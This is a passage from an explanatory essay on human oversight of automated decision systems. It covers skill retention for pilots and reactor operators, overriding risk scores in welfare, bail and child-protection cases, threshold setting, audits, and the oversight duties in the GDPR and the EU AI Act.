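| Minimum practice | 3 take-offs and landings in 90 days | 7 eight-hour or 5 twelve-hour shifts a quarter |
| Can a simulator replace it? | Yes, entirely | No, though it can be used for emergency exercises |
| Return after a lapse | 3 supervised take-offs and landings, with set difficulties | 40 supervised hours, with a plant tour and handovers |

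#### What a count leaves out

The pilot rule does not say how much of each approach a pilot must fly by hand. It also covers only the start and end of a flight, while the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had most trouble with navigation and faulty instruments. Even for landings, three in 90 days is a low requirement. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, or about seven in 90, yet long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. These first officers worked for a European airline, but most of them would probably have met the American requirement.

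In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly more by hand. The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), examined the results. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of their flight time. But according to Gan and Gan's summary of the audit, the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. It also had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation stayed proficient at flying without it.

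AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016) reports that the FAA also lacked a sufficient process for assessing how well pilots monitored the automation. The auditors interviewed managers at nine of 81 airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). That sample is small, but the main finding concerned the FAA's own procedures. The FAA had recommended more manual flying practice without knowing how much pilots were getting, so it could not tell whether its advice had changed anything.

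A benefits office could make the same mistake by requiring each officer to decide ten applications a month without the software. An officer who picks ten simple ones meets the requirement without ever seeing an odd payslip. Gan and Gan propose basing the minimum on how many errors staff must be able to detect without the tool, and testing whether they can. The test would use new cases with known answers, some containing planted errors. It would count false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise an officer could get a perfect score by saying that every case contains an error.

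Such tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 correct cases, an organisation can distinguish staff who detect half of the errors from staff who detect 90%. But it can't reliably detect a decline in the same staff's skill over a single period, so it would have to test at longer intervals, use more cases or combine the results of several people.

The newest American reactor rules drop the fixed count. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed them in March 2026, mainly to speed up the licensing of advanced reactors. The rules are optional, since the older routes remain, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes. Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, the company running a plant designs its own programme for keeping operators proficient and familiar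 with the state of the plant, and the Commission must approve it. The company must also examine its operators at least every 24 months.

This flexibility makes sense if some new reactors need much less from their operators than others. But a company that can choose how much its operators practice has the incentive Gan and Gan describe to reduce that practice as its automation improves. The approval and the examinations are then the main safeguards, so the examinations have to test what operators can do when the automation fails.

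### Can simulation replace live work?

Simulation is the only sensible way to practise some failures, such as a nuclear reactor losing its coolant. Ordinary work also provides little practice with failures, because a reliable system rarely fails. A short-haul pilot may land sixteen times a month without seeing a faulty airspeed reading, but she can practise handling several in an afternoon in a simulator. Simulation can also teach some skills better than live work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by William McGaghie and colleagues, who found that simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for particular medical skills.

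The simulator has to behave like the real system in the ways that matter for the skill. A reactor simulator used to test operators must respond as the plant would, and for some uses the rules require it to model the most recent load of fuel. The plant also has to keep testing the simulator and correct any discrepancies. A simulator a few years out of date could teach operators to expect a response that the plant no longer gives.

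Practice can also be too predictable. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said their regular training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings. They did no better on any of the three instrument failures than the pilots without such practice. Seven people are too few to show that the training was useless, and they may have remembered it inaccurately. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covered a few familiar failures and did not prepare pilots for others.

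An earlier experiment supports this suspicion. In 2013, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as an engine failure, both as they had practiced them in training and in unexpected forms. The pilots handled the familiar versions well, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied more. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail during the next take-off gets practice at responding to the failure, but none at noticing it and little at diagnosing it. Simulations meant to prepare people for every part of a takeover therefore need new faults at unpredictable times, and some sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

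The two practice rules treat simulators differently. A pilot can meet her whole minimum in a simulator, and Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes this as routine for relief pilots on international flights, who get few landings. A reactor operator can practise emergencies in a simulator but still has to work her shifts at the plant. The difference is reasonable because aircraft of the same type handle much the same from one flight to the next, while an operator has to know which pumps are under repair in her own plant this week.

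The benefits office could build a cheap simulator from last year's audited files. Officers would decide the cases without the software, then check their decisions against the audits. They would practise reading payslips, finding the employer's note and applying the rules, and the office could include as many back-pay cases as it wanted. They would get no practice at phoning employers about a payment unless somebody played the employer. They would also need some live applications to learn what employers are paying this year and how applicants are filling in the current form.

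## Rejecting the AI's output or the system

An officer in the benefits office can override a single refusal drafted by the software, or decline to use the software for some or all of her files. The warehouse worker can also object, by asking for a person to decide his application or by disputing the refusal. He can't override the draft himself, but he may be able to get someone to review it.

| Act | Knowledge | Authority | Protection from blame |
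|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding one output | A reason to doubt the output in this case | Power to put a different decision into effect | A mistaken override costs her no more than a mistaken approval |
| Declining to use the system | How well the system does on many such cases, compared with her | Permission and time to work without it | Nobody marks her down for being slower |
| Refusal by the affected person | That software took part, and what it counted against him | A right to make somebody reconsider | He doesn't lose his place in the queue or annoy the people who decide |

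Overriding a single output requires different evidence from declining to use the system. The employer's note about back pay is enough to override one refusal, but it is a poor reason to give up the software, which may still make fewer mistakes than the officer does. The authority an overseer needs can be modest. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone overseeing an AI tool for university applications may have enough power if she can disregard its output and report problems to the supplier.

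### Why an override rate says nothing about quality

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: she throws away a correct answer |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error takes effect | Appropriate rejection: she has a chance to correct the error |

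The last cell is only a chance, because she may replace one wrong answer with another.

Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong, and each reverses 100, an override rate of 10%. The first reverses 80 wrong drafts and 20 correct ones. She leaves 20 errors in place and adds 20, so her applicants get 40 wrong decisions instead of 100. The second picks drafts at random and reverses about 10 wrong ones and 90 correct ones, which leaves about 180 wrong decisions.

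When there are only two possible decisions, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the reversed drafts were wrong. This is demanding when the software is good. If one draft in ten is wrong, the drafts an officer reverses must be more than five times as likely to be wrong as the average draft. The standard is lower for reversing the decision that does more harm when it is wrong. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong award, reversing refusals is worthwhile if more than one in five of the reversed refusals were wrong.

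Risk scores are hard to place in the table, because a defendant with a 20% risk of missing his trial may miss it even if the score was correct. Researchers therefore have to judge overrides of such scores over many cases.

### Algorithm aversion

People often decline a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes are larger. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some participants first saw how accurate a statistical model was on 15 students, some saw how accurate they were themselves, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's next forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

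People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, those who saw both the model's and a person's results were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. In two of the studies, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's errors reduced confidence in that person in only one.

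These participants had the same data as the model, so they had no extra knowledge to justify trusting themselves over it. An officer has such knowledge if she has read a note that the software ignores, or if she has compared fifty of its decisions on irregular incomes with the audits and found that hers were better. Declining to use the software for those files would then be good judgment.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let people adjust a model's forecasts. In a study of 288 people predicting students' test results, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a larger study, 47% chose the model when its forecasts were fixed, and 68% chose it when they could move each one by only 2 percentiles. People who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately,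 mainly because more of them used the model. Limiting the size of changes worked better than limiting their number. In one study, people who could change ten forecasts as much as they liked chose the model more often but forecast no more accurately than people who could change none.

Letting people adjust a model's output by 2 percentiles is an easy way to get them to use a good model, but it does little for oversight. The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so an adjustment that small could not correct a serious mistake. It might also make people just as willing to use a bad model. For an officer facing a wrong refusal, such a small adjustment would be close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

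### Call workers and faulty risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County gave researchers a rare chance to see whether professionals reject the right outputs. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the system marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. The county later found that the software had miscalculated some inputs, often as zero.

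In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the system marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were therefore more likely to override a wrong mark, although they still followed most of the wrong ones.

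Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and accepted for services more than half of those in the first group and 15% of those in the second.

The study measures agreement with a recalculated score, which can itself be wrong about a child. Most of the displayed scores were also close to the recalculated ones, so the workers usually didn't face glaring errors. But they clearly used more than the displayed score. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct information.

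The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after its introduction would do as well, but they can't tell from their data. If these newer workers never learn to interpret the records, they may have the same right to override the tool as their older colleagues but be much less able to use it. The tool didn't explain its scores. Explanations might have helped workers notice the fault, or might have led them not to open the records at all.

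A later field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025), gave risk scores to some teams and withheld them from others. Giving teams the scores reduced racial disparities in harm among children with low scores. This is evidence that people using a score can do some good, but the experiment only compared teams with and without scores, so it doesn't show which overrides were right.

### Overrides that add error or disparity

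*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) found much worse overrides among 554 members of the public. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss court or be arrested if released before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score.

Among defendants who neither missed court nor were arrested again, participants without the score wrongly rated 17.7% as high-risk, and participants with the score wrongly rated 14.8%. The score alone would have wrongly rated 10.1%. Participants did better with the score, but they departed from it in 59% of their predictions and so improved less than they could have.

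Participants also departed from the score differently for Black and white defendants. They raised the estimate for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white defendants, and lowered it for 29.2% of Black defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. Race did not significantly predict these departures once Green and Chen accounted for factors such as earlier arrests and convictions. But the score already included a defendant's criminal record, so participants were counting it twice, and Black defendants had longer records on average.

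Apart from race and gender, participants saw only the facts that the model had used, so their overrides were unlikely to be useful. The call workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, had a great deal of extra information.

Judges also have extra information, but most of them don't seem to use it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of bail judges in a US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These are all estimates because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial.

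Taking away every judge's right to override would therefore prevent many bad decisions, but it would also lose the contributions of the best judges. It would be better to find out which judges override well, but we can't tell from their override rates or their confidence. In Green and Chen's experiment, the more confident participants did slightly worse.

In Kentucky, judges often did not follow a risk assessment's recommendations to release defendants. A 2011 law required judges to consider the assessment, which recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. According to a study that Green and Chen summarise, the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back. That study found no effect on racial disparities, but another Kentucky study, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that they widened, partly because judges overrode low and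 moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges departed from sentencing recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other goals. A judge who gives a shorter sentence because she thinks a longer one would be unjust is not making a forecasting error. The tool brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In an earlier version of the paper, judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that a risk score can instead lead officials to focus on risk at the expense of other values.

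All of these tools produce a number or a recommendation, so the results may not carry over to current language models. When a model drafts a whole letter, the officer can examine its reasons and reject one paragraph while keeping the rest. Recent chatbot trials have mainly measured the harm from following wrong advice, which leaves out cases where people rejected correct advice. In the 2025 trial with physicians in Pakistan, about 30% of participants never consulted the chatbot. They avoided its planted errors but would also have missed its correct answers.

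### Blame

A judge who releases a defendant risks public blame if he commits a crime. A recommendation to release him gives her some protection from that blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright interprets this as a sign that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes.

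Public pressure can also make judges less willing to reject a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial barely changed, so following the recommendations more often did little for public safety.

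An office creates similar pressure if it makes officers justify their overrides but not their approvals. It could instead audit a random sample of both and check whether each decision was reasonable given the information in the file at the time.

### Does rejecting preserve skill?

An officer who rejects a draft and decides the application herself practises the work that verifying tends to remove. This practice may be enough to stop an existing skill from fading, but she gets it only on the files she chooses to reject. If she never notices back pay, she will not reject the drafts that would give her practice at noticing it.

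An officer who declines to use the software also needs to find out whether her own decisions were right. Otherwise, she could make the same mistake for years with every applicant who has an irregular income, and become more sure of herself each time. Judges have this problem whenever they detain someone, because they never learn what that person would have done if released.

In a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen had 1,156 people predict defendants' behaviour and another 732 predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Some people worked without the model. Others made a prediction, then saw the model's prediction for the same case and could revise their own. The accuracy score ran from 0 to 1, and answering "50%" every time would give 0.75.

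People who worked alone on the defendants averaged 0.750, no better than if they had answered "50%" every time. Those who saw the model's prediction after making their own for each case averaged 0.772 on the predictions they made before seeing it. For the loans, the two groups averaged 0.757 and 0.799. Seeing the model's answers to earlier cases seems to have taught people something that working alone did not. This counts against the view that avoiding AI is the best way to learn, but the participants were beginners in a single session, so the experiment can't show what years of rejecting AI would do to an expert.

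The kind of feedback matters too. Another group saw the model's prediction and then learned what the defendant had done. They averaged 0.751, compared with 0.774 for people who saw the prediction but not the outcome. After the first outcome, many moved their predictions towards 0% or 100%, as if a single result had shown that the risk was all or nothing. An audit that explains why an applicant was entitled to the allowance would teach an officer more than one that only marks the decision right or wrong.

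Declining the software also slows the work. If deciding a file by hand takes 30 minutes and checking a good draft takes 12, an officer working without the software finishes two files an hour instead of five. She may also make errors the software would have helped her avoid. An office that wants its staff to keep practising can schedule some unaided work, with feedback, instead of relying on them to distrust the software.

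### When the affected person objects

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that debate about oversight should centre on the person subject to the decision. Most of that debate concerns the professional who uses the system, but a judge or caseworker may exercise sound judgment while the person she is judging has no opportunity to understand, question or reshape the decision.

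Ji is mainly concerned with large, often irreversible choices about how to live. "Opting" means facing such a choice as one's own. The illusion arises when a system has already determined which futures look realistic, so that a person seems to choose but has little part in forming the choice. A housing allowance is a smaller matter, but Ji's criticism of research on *recourse* (what a person could change to get a different decision) applies to it well. Such research usually begins after somebody else has decided what counts as a good result.

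The office could truthfully tell the warehouse worker that he would have qualified if he had earned less in March. This would be useless to him, because it still mistakenly treats his back pay as normal income. He needs a way to challenge that mistake. He also knows why his March pay was high, which the officer may not know, so letting him object adds information that better training for officers cannot supply.

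But the officer who handles his objection has to know that back pay can matter, find or request the employer's note, and have the authority to reverse the decision. If she has only approved drafts for the past two years, she may compare his payslip with the income limit, as the software did, and refuse him again. This is a strong reply to any proposal to replace skilled officers with a right of appeal, but it doesn't defeat Ji's argument, because a skilled officer can't consider an explanation that the applicant had no chance to give.

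Successful objections could also help officers keep their skill, since an officer learns from each one that she approved a wrong refusal and why it was wrong. But they are a biased sample, because nobody appeals against an allowance he should not have received. Ji points out that disadvantaged people are less familiar with institutions and have fewer people they trust to guide them. Some of those with the best cases may therefore never object, so a month without complaints is weak evidence that the refusals were correct.

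An applicant might also refuse from the start to have software involved. If 50 of the month's 1,000 applicants did so, and each file took half an hour, the office would need 25 hours from officers who can still decide without the software. Where the law gives people a right to human intervention, the office needs such officers even if the software never breaks down. It must also decide these files about as quickly as the others, because an applicant who is behind on his rent can't realistically refuse the software if that adds six weeks to the wait.

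## Regulating the system instead of deciding cases

The manager of the benefits office sets the rules that determine whether anyone opens the warehouse worker's file, though she will never open it herself. She chooses which applications the software may decide alone, the level of confidence required, and which applications it must pass to an officer (escalation). She also decides how many finished decisions the office audits and under what conditions she would withdraw the software.

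Public law regulates the office, and the manager regulates its software. She can't change the income limit, which Parliament sets, but she decides how the software treats a payslip that exceeds it. If she tells the software to ignore one unusually high month, which she can do in an afternoon without a vote, she has in effect interpreted the law for every future applicant.

### How one threshold changes many decisions

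Suppose the software gives each draft a confidence, its estimate of the probability that the draft is correct. The manager drops her rule that every refusal must go to an officer. Drafts with at least 90% confidence now go out without approval, and officers check the rest. They spend 12 minutes on each draft, catch two thirds of the wrong ones and never reverse a correct one. These invented figures describe a typical month.

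| Confidence | Applications | Wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 12 |
| 90% to 95% | 200 | 15 |
| 80% to 90% | 120 | 18 |
| Below 80% | 80 | 30 |

The officers are busy, so she considers lowering the threshold to 80%.

| Threshold | Sent without approval | Checked by officers | Wrong decisions nobody checked | Wrong decisions officers missed | All wrong decisions | Officers' time |
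|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 200 | 27 | 16 | 43 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 920 | 80 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 16 hours |

By lowering the threshold from 90% to 80%, she would remove the check from 120 applications a month. This would save 24 hours of work a month but let through 12 more wrong decisions, so the higher threshold takes two hours of officers' time for each error it prevents. Whether that time is well spent depends on the error. A tenant can lose his home because of a wrong refusal, while the office can sometimes recover a wrong award. She could therefore keep 90% for refusals and use 80% for awards.

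The lower threshold also makes the software harder to withdraw. If the manager had to stop using it, her officers would have to decide all 1,000 applications by hand, which would take 500 hours a month instead of the 16 they were used to. She would struggle to withdraw it unless the office had people with the time and skill to take over.

A bad rule does more harm than an officer's misreading of one payslip because it harms everyone it applies to. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper on human oversight, describes Robodebt, an Australian system that ran from 2016 to 2019. The system compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices without adequate review. Many of the calculations spread annual income evenly across the year, which made people with irregular earnings look as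 if they had under-reported their income. In 2020 the Australian government announced that it would repay about 470,000 debts.

Robodebt had human reviewers, but management gave them targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The rules managers set for staff can therefore undo those they set for the software. The EDPS gives another example from Poland, where job centre advisers could override a system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

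### What the software should pass to a person

Neither threshold would help the warehouse worker. His March pay is plainly above the limit, so the software may assign 98% confidence to its refusal. That figure doesn't reflect the employer's note, because the software didn't use it.

The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will pass unusual cases to a person, since a system may fail to detect that a case is beyond its abilities. It recommends that a welfare system alert a person when, for example, income records conflict with the declared income or there are signs of undocumented hardship. These rules depend on features of the file instead of the software's confidence. The manager could escalate every refusal in which one month's pay is far above the others, or every file that contains a letter from an employer, but only if she knows that these features matter.

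Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal method, conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people decided more accurately when they could choose only from the set. However, the standard guarantee is an average over all cases. If applicants with back pay make up 3% of the total, the system could be wrong about every one of them and still meet a 95% guarantee. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble those the developers used to set up the system.

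### Skills for writing rules

The manager needs to know enough statistics to understand what an audit can show. Suppose she has 20 of the 800 unapproved letters audited each month, and 27 of the 800 are wrong. The sample will contain no errors about half the time. If ten of the 800 applicants have back pay, the sample will include none of them in about three months out of four.

The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with extra scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also points out that an audit of finished decisions finds errors only after they may have done harm. An audit focused on low-confidence decisions would miss the warehouse worker again, so the manager should also audit some confident refusals, including those of people with irregular incomes.

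Knowing the cases helps an officer interpret what the audit finds. A statistician might notice that refusals rise every March without knowing that a large employer settles its pay disputes then. An experienced officer would know this, but she might also base a rule on one memorable applicant. If she once caught somebody with a forged employer's letter, she may demand originals from everyone and delay hundreds of honest applications.

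The hardest skill may be noticing what the records omit. A database may record monthly income but not why it changed, and it contains nothing about people who gave up halfway through the form. If the manager starts requiring a document that some applicants can't easily get, and this deters them from applying, the number of wrong refusals may even fall.

Regulating the system gives her practice in statistics and writing rules, but hardly any in deciding applications. Her knowledge of the cases will slowly go out of date unless she still reads whole files, visits the counter or takes part in the audits.

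### When the dashboard improves because checking gets worse

With a thousand decisions a month, the manager has to rely on summaries. Suppose her dashboard measures the software's accuracy as the share of escalated drafts that officers approve. With the 90% threshold, officers receive 200 drafts a month, of which 48 are wrong, so the software's true accuracy on these drafts is 76%. If officers catch 32 of the errors, the dashboard shows 84%. If they become tired and catch only 10, it shows 95%.

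A manager who sees 95% and decides that nothing needs her attention is making an error of omission, a form of automation bias. Her mistake is similar to that of someone who follows a drafted letter, except that she has followed the dashboard. This extends the evidence by analogy, since the experiments covered so far tested people working on individual cases. A manager has more time than a radiologist with a queue of images and can have files pulled to test a figure, but she may never hear that a figure was misleading.

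Agreement rates from real systems are just as ambiguous. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses domestic violence risk, in 95% of cases. The system may have been right nearly every time, or the police may have rarely questioned it.

To find out, an office can have someone decide a random sample of files without seeing the software's answers, then compare the two sets of answers and investigate every disagreement. At half an hour per file, the 24 hours saved by the lower threshold would be enough to check 48 files a month. The officers who decide them would also get some practice.

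### Who will write the next rules?

Today's rule-setters learned from cases that their successors will not handle, which creates a succession problem. The manager knows about back pay because she spent ten years deciding applications by hand. Her successor will probably be one of today's junior officers, who approve drafts or watch totals. He may understand the software better than she does but may never have had to find out why a payslip looked odd.

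The loss might not show at first, because the successor inherits her rules and they still work. It would show when something changed, such as a new kind of contract with very uneven pay. He would have to recognise that the old definition of "unusually high" no longer fits, and he could not learn this from the software's past decisions, because they all applied that definition.

The evidence for this is indirect. In 1983, Bainbridge reported the same worry about plant operators, and the Trio experiment found that programmers learned less with an assistant. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised a related question about hotline workers who join after a risk score is in use. None of these studies followed people who went on to write rules. Gan and Gan acknowledge that even for checking, a skill that is easier to test, the existing evidence doesn't isolate the effect of a change in practice on later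 unaided performance.

There are also reasons to expect less trouble. Actuaries set insurance premiums without having settled claims themselves, and they can ask the people who do. A successor who reads two hundred audited files in a month may see more unusual cases than his predecessor saw in a year. But these remedies work only if somebody can still audit a file properly and the claims staff whom actuaries consult still know the work.

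An office can't detect the problem by counting staff. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine learning conference where submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025 and the number of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviewers' reports and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9%. This is a shortage of people rather than skill, but it shows that a senior role doesn't automatically keep up with the junior role below it. Gan and Gan suggest recording which producing and checking tasks people still do after an organisation introduces AI, and what feedback they get. This record would show the manager whether any future rule-setter is still learning the cases, but not how much that person has learned.

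### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws and guidelines try to make government algorithms safe by requiring a person to oversee individual decisions. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

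Green first argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Officials with real discretion tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Policies that call for "meaningful" involvement don't define it, and the things they associate with it, such as explanations, often don't help. He draws on research into automation bias and his own experiments with Chen.

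Green's second argument is that oversight requirements legitimise flawed systems. If an algorithm is too unreliable to use alone, the agency should improve it or stop using it. A requirement for human oversight lets the agency use it anyway, and leaves a junior official to take the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because they chose to deploy the system.

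Green finds a similar evasion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

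He proposes that institutions justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first write a report showing that using the algorithm would not cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights, and that the algorithm suits the decision. Two considerations determine how large a role the algorithm may play.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
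| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would need evidence that people can provide it. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, and continuing to monitor oversight after adoption. The agency would then publish the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve it. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

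#### Objections to Green's argument

The evidence on overseers is more mixed than Green suggests in his first argument. He mentions the hotline workers in Allegheny County, who corrected some faulty scores using information the software lacked. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which people caught a system's errors, and they warn against dismissing human oversight before it is clear what makes it effective. Green considers it an open question how much oversight could improve with better training and design, though he doubts that these could fully fix it.

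Green's examples show officials using human oversight to defend an algorithm, but they don't show that the officials would have given it up without that defence. If an agency would use the algorithm either way, an overseer who catches only a third of its errors still does some good. Green has a good reply for the most serious cases, which is that even if perfect oversight removed every false match from a facial recognition system, it would not make mass surveillance acceptable.

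His proposal also moves the difficulty to people who may be no better prepared. The agency that wants the algorithm writes the justification, and council members may not understand the experiments in it. An experiment before adoption would test officers who still know the work, and the same officers might fail it after five years of approving drafts. The monitoring he suggests, such as checking overrides for racial disparities, would not measure their unaided skill, so the agency would have to repeat the test both with and without the algorithm.

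Even so, Green's central demand seems right. An agency that counts on a person to catch errors should have to show that she can.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has several exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities have advised that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from the article. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap that Green describes when it ruled, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

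The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it still had to enter negotiations on the final law. The existing article therefore remains in force.

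The AI Act sets more detailed duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to make effective oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness offers limited protection, since training doesn't prevent the bias. The provider also can't control how many letters an office gives each officer to check. Sterz and colleagues find Article 14 concrete about a stop button but vague about what it means to understand a system.

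Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people support. Several of the article's other duties would fall to somebody in the benefits manager's role. A deployer must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months in most cases, and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

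These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The benefits software would probably be one of these. For systems built into regulated products, such as machinery or lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

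The legal meaning of "overseer" varies. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) distinguishes an overseer who makes the final decision, like an officer who signs refusals, from one who operates the system, like an officer who watches the totals. In the third form, human oversight is an input in the supply chain that produces an automated service. Goldenfein argues that organisations use these forms to manage efficiency, control and liability. An office could comply with a law by adding an overseer and still arrange the work so that she has little influence but takes much of the blame.

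The EDPS paper, which is not a legal interpretation, suggests ways to make this harder. It presents the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into oversight by requiring organisations to justify their systems, having several people share decisions, and limiting the terms of auditors and review panels. Limited terms make an auditor less likely to grow too close to the office she audits. But the office then needs a steady supply of new auditors who know the cases, and the succession problem could make them hard to find.

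The AI Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent. Gan and Gan add that it also does not specify how anyone should verify their competence for periods when the automated part is unavailable. American pilots and reactor operators must complete a minimum amount of practice, but the Act sets no such requirement. In December 2027, the benefits office could comply by appointing officers who learned to do the work by hand. If they then approve drafts for five years, the Act arguably still requires them to be competent, but it prescribes no test of whether they are.

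## Choosing a configuration

The law leaves the benefits office largely free to decide whether its officers cooperate with the software, verify its drafts or watch it run. The manager will first want to know which arrangement gets the most applications right. In experiments, people and software together have not, on average, outperformed the better of the two alone. This may surprise her, since each can catch what the other misses.

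### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but it did worse than whichever did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

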